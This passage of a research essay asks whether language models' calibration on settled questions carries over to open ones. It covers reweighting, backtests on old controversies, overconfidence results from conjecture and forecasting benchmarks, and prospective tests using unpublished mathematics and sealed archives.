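The assumption that calibration carries over holds if, among questions with the same stated confidence, whether a question has been settled is unrelated to whether the model is right. This might be roughly true in a field where disputes end whenever somebody happens to pay for the decisive study. It fails badly in the earlier example, where the model is right on 82% of settled questions and 44% of open ones.

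If settled and open questions differ only in features that a tester can record, reweighting can repair the comparison. The tester sorts the questions into groups by field, age of dispute or kind of evidence, and then calculates, for one confidence level,

accuracy on open questions = Σ (group's share of open questions) × (accuracy on settled questions in that group)

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to its answers on 100 settled questions, and is right on 80 of them.

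| Main evidence | Settled questions | Right on settled questions | Share of open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 80 | 85% | 30% |
| Observation and argument only | 20 | 60% | 70% |

The estimate for open questions is 0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 60%, or 67.5%. The model is perfectly calibrated on the settled questions as a whole but probably overconfident by about 12 points on the open ones. The estimate has a margin of error of about 15 points, compared with 8 for the plain average, because it depends mainly on the 20 questions in the second row.

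Reweighting works only if settled and open questions in the same group are alike. Experts' ratings of how predictable each answer is are worth recording, because in *SciPredict* the models' accuracy rose with such ratings but not with the models' own confidence. However, experts would know how the settled controversies ended, and hindsight would make those look more predictable.

A tester can also check the transfer assumption on past disputes by taking questions that were open in 1900 and treating those settled by 1930 as the backtest and those settled between 1930 and 2000 as the open questions. If claims the model rated 70% likely were true 75% of the time in the early group and 60% in the late group, people should trust the model less on disputes that have lasted longer. Nobody appears to have run this test, and it would still leave out questions that never settled.

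### Questions unlike any that were settled

Reweighting can't help with a group that contains open questions but no settled ones, because the formula requires the model's accuracy on settled questions in that group. Any accuracy from 0 to 100% on the group's open questions is consistent with the backtest, and adding questions from other groups doesn't narrow the range. A statistician could extend a trend from the most similar groups, but would have to assume that the trend continues.

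Many philosophical questions have stayed open for a long time with little help from observation. People have argued for more than 2,000 years about whether anyone has free will, and there is no prospect of an experiment that most philosophers would accept as decisive. A tester would need settled questions that had stayed open about as long with as little help from observation, and there are hardly any. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1912 that once people have definite knowledge of a subject, they stop calling it philosophy. For example, Greek philosophers argued about whether matter consists of atoms, and physicists settled the question with experiments in the early twentieth century. A model's score on that question is some evidence of its calibration on disputes that experiments can end, but little evidence of its calibration on free will.

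Philosophers have settled a few questions by argument alone. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used two short examples to convince most of them that a justified true belief need not be knowledge. But calibration on questions that a three-page paper can settle is probably a poor guide to calibration on questions that are still open after two thousand years of argument. Some old questions may also have no answer, perhaps because they rest on a confused idea, and then it isn't clear what it would mean for a model's 70% confidence in an answer to be right.

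Shulman's plan to extend tested rules of reasoning to philosophy assumes only that the rules that did best on checkable questions will still do better than the alternatives. The probabilities don't have to stay accurate. This seems more plausible than assuming that calibration fully carries over, but no score on philosophical questions can confirm it.

Testers can still catch some mistakes without knowing any answers. If a model gives 60% to the claim that free will is compatible with determinism and 60% to the claim that it isn't, at least one number is wrong. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applied checks of this kind to forecasts about events up to 2028. Its training method made a small model 44% better on one set of consistency measures, and earlier research had found that such measures correlate strongly with forecasting performance.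 But that correlation was measured on questions that were eventually answered, so it may not hold for questions that stay open. A model can also pass the free will check without being well calibrated, by giving 50% to every claim and its opposite.

### How much calibration varies

Some of the worst overconfidence on record comes from mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* describes an August 2026 test in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. Researchers later removed 13 that had already been solved or were badly stated. On the remaining 87, the model's average estimate of its chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time, or the roughly 0.09 by answering 10%.

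| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.714, based on nine successes and 78 failures. A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems with estimates of at least 75% would have solved 24% of them, compared with 7% of the rest. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so dividing them all by six would have left it unchanged while bringing their average very close to the actual success rate.

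These estimates concern the model's own success, not whether the conjectures are true. A model could be 95% sure that a conjecture is true, be well calibrated in such judgements, and have no chance of proving it. The way the model chose its problems also exaggerates its overconfidence. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a list of problems with high estimates will include many whose estimates are too high. The model might have been less overconfident on a random list of conjectures.

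Results on ordinary events are milder. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) introduced KalshiBench, which uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and tested five models on 300 questions about sports, politics, entertainment and other subjects. All of the questions resolved after the models' training cutoffs. The answer was "yes" to 40% of them, so a forecaster who said 40% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.24.

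| Model | Answers right | Average confidence | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.227 | 0.120 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.347 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.346 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.433 | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.339 | 0.284 |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat 0.24. Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident and that extended reasoning worsens calibration, because GPT-5.2 reasoned the longest and scored worst.

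The errors may be so large partly because some models misread the prompt, which asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a probability of at least 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, yet 65% of its answers were right, which would be impossible if it had answered "yes" nearly every time. It must often have answered "no" and then given a number above 50%, which was probably its confidence in "no" but was scored as confidence in "yes". The figures for every model except Claude show signs of the same problem. Comparing average confidence with accuracy suggests that GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 points and Claude by about five. A controversy backtest could have the same problem, and asking about both a claim and its opposite would reveal it.

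Claude's Brier score also varied by subject, from 0.17 on 24 questions about elections to 0.36 on 19 questions about whether public figures would mention particular things. Some of that variation reflects how predictable the events were, and both samples were small.

Other sets of questions give different results. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models' probabilities for football outcomes roughly matched how often those outcomes happened, with no consistent bias. But these were averages over seven model versions, and averaging tends to cancel out the overconfidence of individual versions.

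The same model can also be overconfident on one type of question and underconfident on another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions of four types. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and about exact words in well-known books, but slightly underconfident about "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Lowering its confidence across the board because of the puzzle results would therefore have made its calibration on the unknowable questions worse. The best-calibrated models also tended to give 25% confidence, the rate for random guessing among four options, on unknowable questions that they answered correctly far more than 25% of the time.

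### Better calibration sometimes carries over

Training a model to be calibrated on one kind of question can improve its calibration on others. Chandak and colleagues generated about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them, rewarding both correct answers and good Brier scores. The model's calibration then improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting, which covered short factual questions, graduate-level science and a range of academic subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on mathematics, whose calibration improved on science and trivia questions.

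These results suggest that caution is partly a general tendency, which gives some reason to expect it on open questions too. But all the new questions had known answers, and most were exam-style. The model's calibration on them improved, but it may still not have been good.

Sometimes nothing useful carries over. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) describes two existing ways to adjust confidence for a new subject. One gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones, and the other relies on the ranking of answers staying fairly stable even when the probabilities are wrong. On very hard biomedical questions, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which means the model's confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so neither adjustment can work there. The same could happen on open questions, and nobody could tell from the confidence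 alone.

### What a backtest could be used for

Severe overconfidence takes the least evidence to show. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to each of 30 unrelated claims, and only 18 are true. A calibrated model would do that badly about once in 65,000 tries. This would be good reason to distrust the model's 90% on open questions, unless someone showed that it does better there. Leakage usually makes a model look better, so a failure despite leakage is even more worrying. The tester still has to rule out other causes, such as a test full of cases where the favored view lost, wrong labels, or a model that misunderstood which answer its probability referred to.

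Using settled questions to compare methods, such as two prompts for the same model, requires that the method that does better on them also does better on open questions, even if both methods do worse there.

Comparing models is harder, because the standard scores reward accuracy as well as calibration. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the example of models that state the same confidence for every answer. At 90% confidence, a model that is right 80% of the time has a Brier score of 0.17, and one that is right 60% of the time has a score of 0.33. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of controlling for differences in accuracy. The model that originally looked better calibrated stayed ahead under all three in only 28% of their 120 comparisons.

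However, one of these controls can mislead because it gives extra weight to the stronger model's mistakes until both models appear equally accurate. Suppose one model is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, while the other is right 60% of the time. Reweighting the first model's accuracy to 60% would make it look overconfident by 20 points, although its confidence was justified. It seems better to report accuracy and calibration separately.

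A correction to stated probabilities learned on settled questions works on open ones only if the error has about the same size and direction on both. Dividing by six would have fixed the average in the conjecture study, but it would turn a reasonable 90% about continental drift today into 15%. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), corrections learned on a set of school mathematics problems improved calibration on a harder version of the set, but corrections learned on the harder version generally made calibration worse on the original. If settled questions are easier than open ones, applying corrections from settled to open questions resembles the case that worked, but the two sets of school problems are much more alike than settled and open controversies are.

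Certifying the model's confidence on open questions requires assuming that its calibration on settled questions carries over at every confidence level the certificate covers. It also requires many questions at each level. Measuring accuracy near 90% to within three percentage points, for example, takes about 380 independent questions at that confidence level alone.

Experiments with a related kind of guarantee are discouraging. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that lets a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, chosen to keep the error rate below a set limit. When researchers set the threshold on one multiple-choice test and applied it to another, two of the models couldn't answer any questions. The paper concludes that certifying the error rate on a new set of questions requires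 examples from that set with known answers, which open questions don't have.

### Recording predictions now

A tester can avoid leakage and hindsight by recording a model's probabilities before anyone knows the answers. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) outlines a procedure for a related task. The tester date-stamps the model, prompts, background material and forecasts, fixes the scoring rules in advance, and uses them to score the stored forecasts after the deadline. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) also recommends testing forecasters on questions that were unresolved during training.

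Mathematics has ready-made lists of open questions. As of August 2026, nobody had proved any of the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and the conjectures collected by Adamczewski could also be used. A tester could record the probability a model gives to each conjecture being true, which would test its judgement of claims rather than its estimate of its own ability. Later models could be added if the tester excludes conjectures resolved before their training cutoffs. The remaining conjectures will tend to be harder, though, so scores from different years won't be directly comparable.

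The order in which conjectures get resolved can still distort the results. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave a random sample of 200 recent conjectures to a series of GPT models in three rounds. In the first round, 49 of the 82 proposed resolutions were counterexamples; in the third, 6 of 17 were. A tester who scored predictions after the first round would see a larger share of false conjectures than one who waited, and a model that doubts most conjectures would look better than it should.

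Some of the counterexamples disproved only the literal wording of a conjecture. One was a graph with a single point, which the mathematicians who posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude. A tester should decide in advance whether to count such a conjecture as false.

Outside mathematics, most of the answers would take years or decades to arrive. A possible shortcut is to test whether good short-term forecasters are also good long-term ones, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) listed as an open research question. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers a partial test with people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 participants, and experts and forecasters with strong track records did about equally well on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those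 were 38 of the 172 questions, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The organisers also wanted to know whether short-term accuracy was linked to long-term forecasts. Until the long-term questions resolve too, such a link can only show which long-term views the accurate forecasters hold, not whether those views are right.

### Sealed archives and unpublished results

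Some answers already exist but haven't reached any model's training text. Gill and colleagues designed their retrodiction tournaments for historians, but an AI model could enter one. Britain's National Archives, for example, keeps many government documents closed for 20 years, and people usually know which ones. A tester could record a model's predictions about these documents shortly before their release and score the predictions soon afterwards.

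This would allow a test of the strongest current models without a weak vintage model or instructions to forget. Gill and colleagues give an example of the kind of mistake it could reveal. At least one historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively stopped being an issue in 1940. Archival discoveries later showed that the debts had caused tension between the two countries for decades. Someone could have asked a model for the probability that documents from the 1950s would mention a dispute over the debts.

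Gill and colleagues also suggest that historians publish predictions before visiting an archive, or check predictions in existing books against new documents. The second approach needs no new participants, but old predictions are often vague and rarely include a confidence level. A model can give a probability for every question, so a tournament would suit it better.

Unpublished research can test calibration in much the same way. Jenne and colleagues describe the First Proof project, which collects mathematical questions whose answers its contributors have found but not published. Contributors could supply a mixture of true and false statements and ask a model for the probability that each is true.

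| Test | Why the model shouldn't know the answer | Wait for a score | Questions that get no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest on old controversies | Its training text is old, or the tester tries to suppress what it knows | None | Those that never settled |
| Predictions recorded now | Nobody knows it yet | Often years | Those still open at the deadline |
| Newly released archives | The documents were closed | Days to months | Those the documents don't answer |
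| Unpublished research | The researchers haven't released it | None | Those the researchers couldn't answer |

Archives also have selection problems. Governments may hold back the most sensitive documents for longer, and organisers may prefer documents that surprised them. Drawing at random from everything in a release would remove the effect of the organisers' preferences, but the sample would still lack any documents the government had held back.

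Documents are also better at settling what somebody said or did than why events happened. A cabinet minute can show that a minister opposed a war, but historians may still disagree about what caused it. Gill and colleagues suggest that scholars with rival interpretations agree in advance on which predictions would count for each side. A tester could use such an agreement to partly test a model on open questions. Before the documents are released, the model would give a probability for each interpretation and for what the documents will show if that interpretation is correct. After the release, the tester could check the predictions about the documents and see whether the model changes its probabilities for the interpretations by as much as its earlier answers imply.
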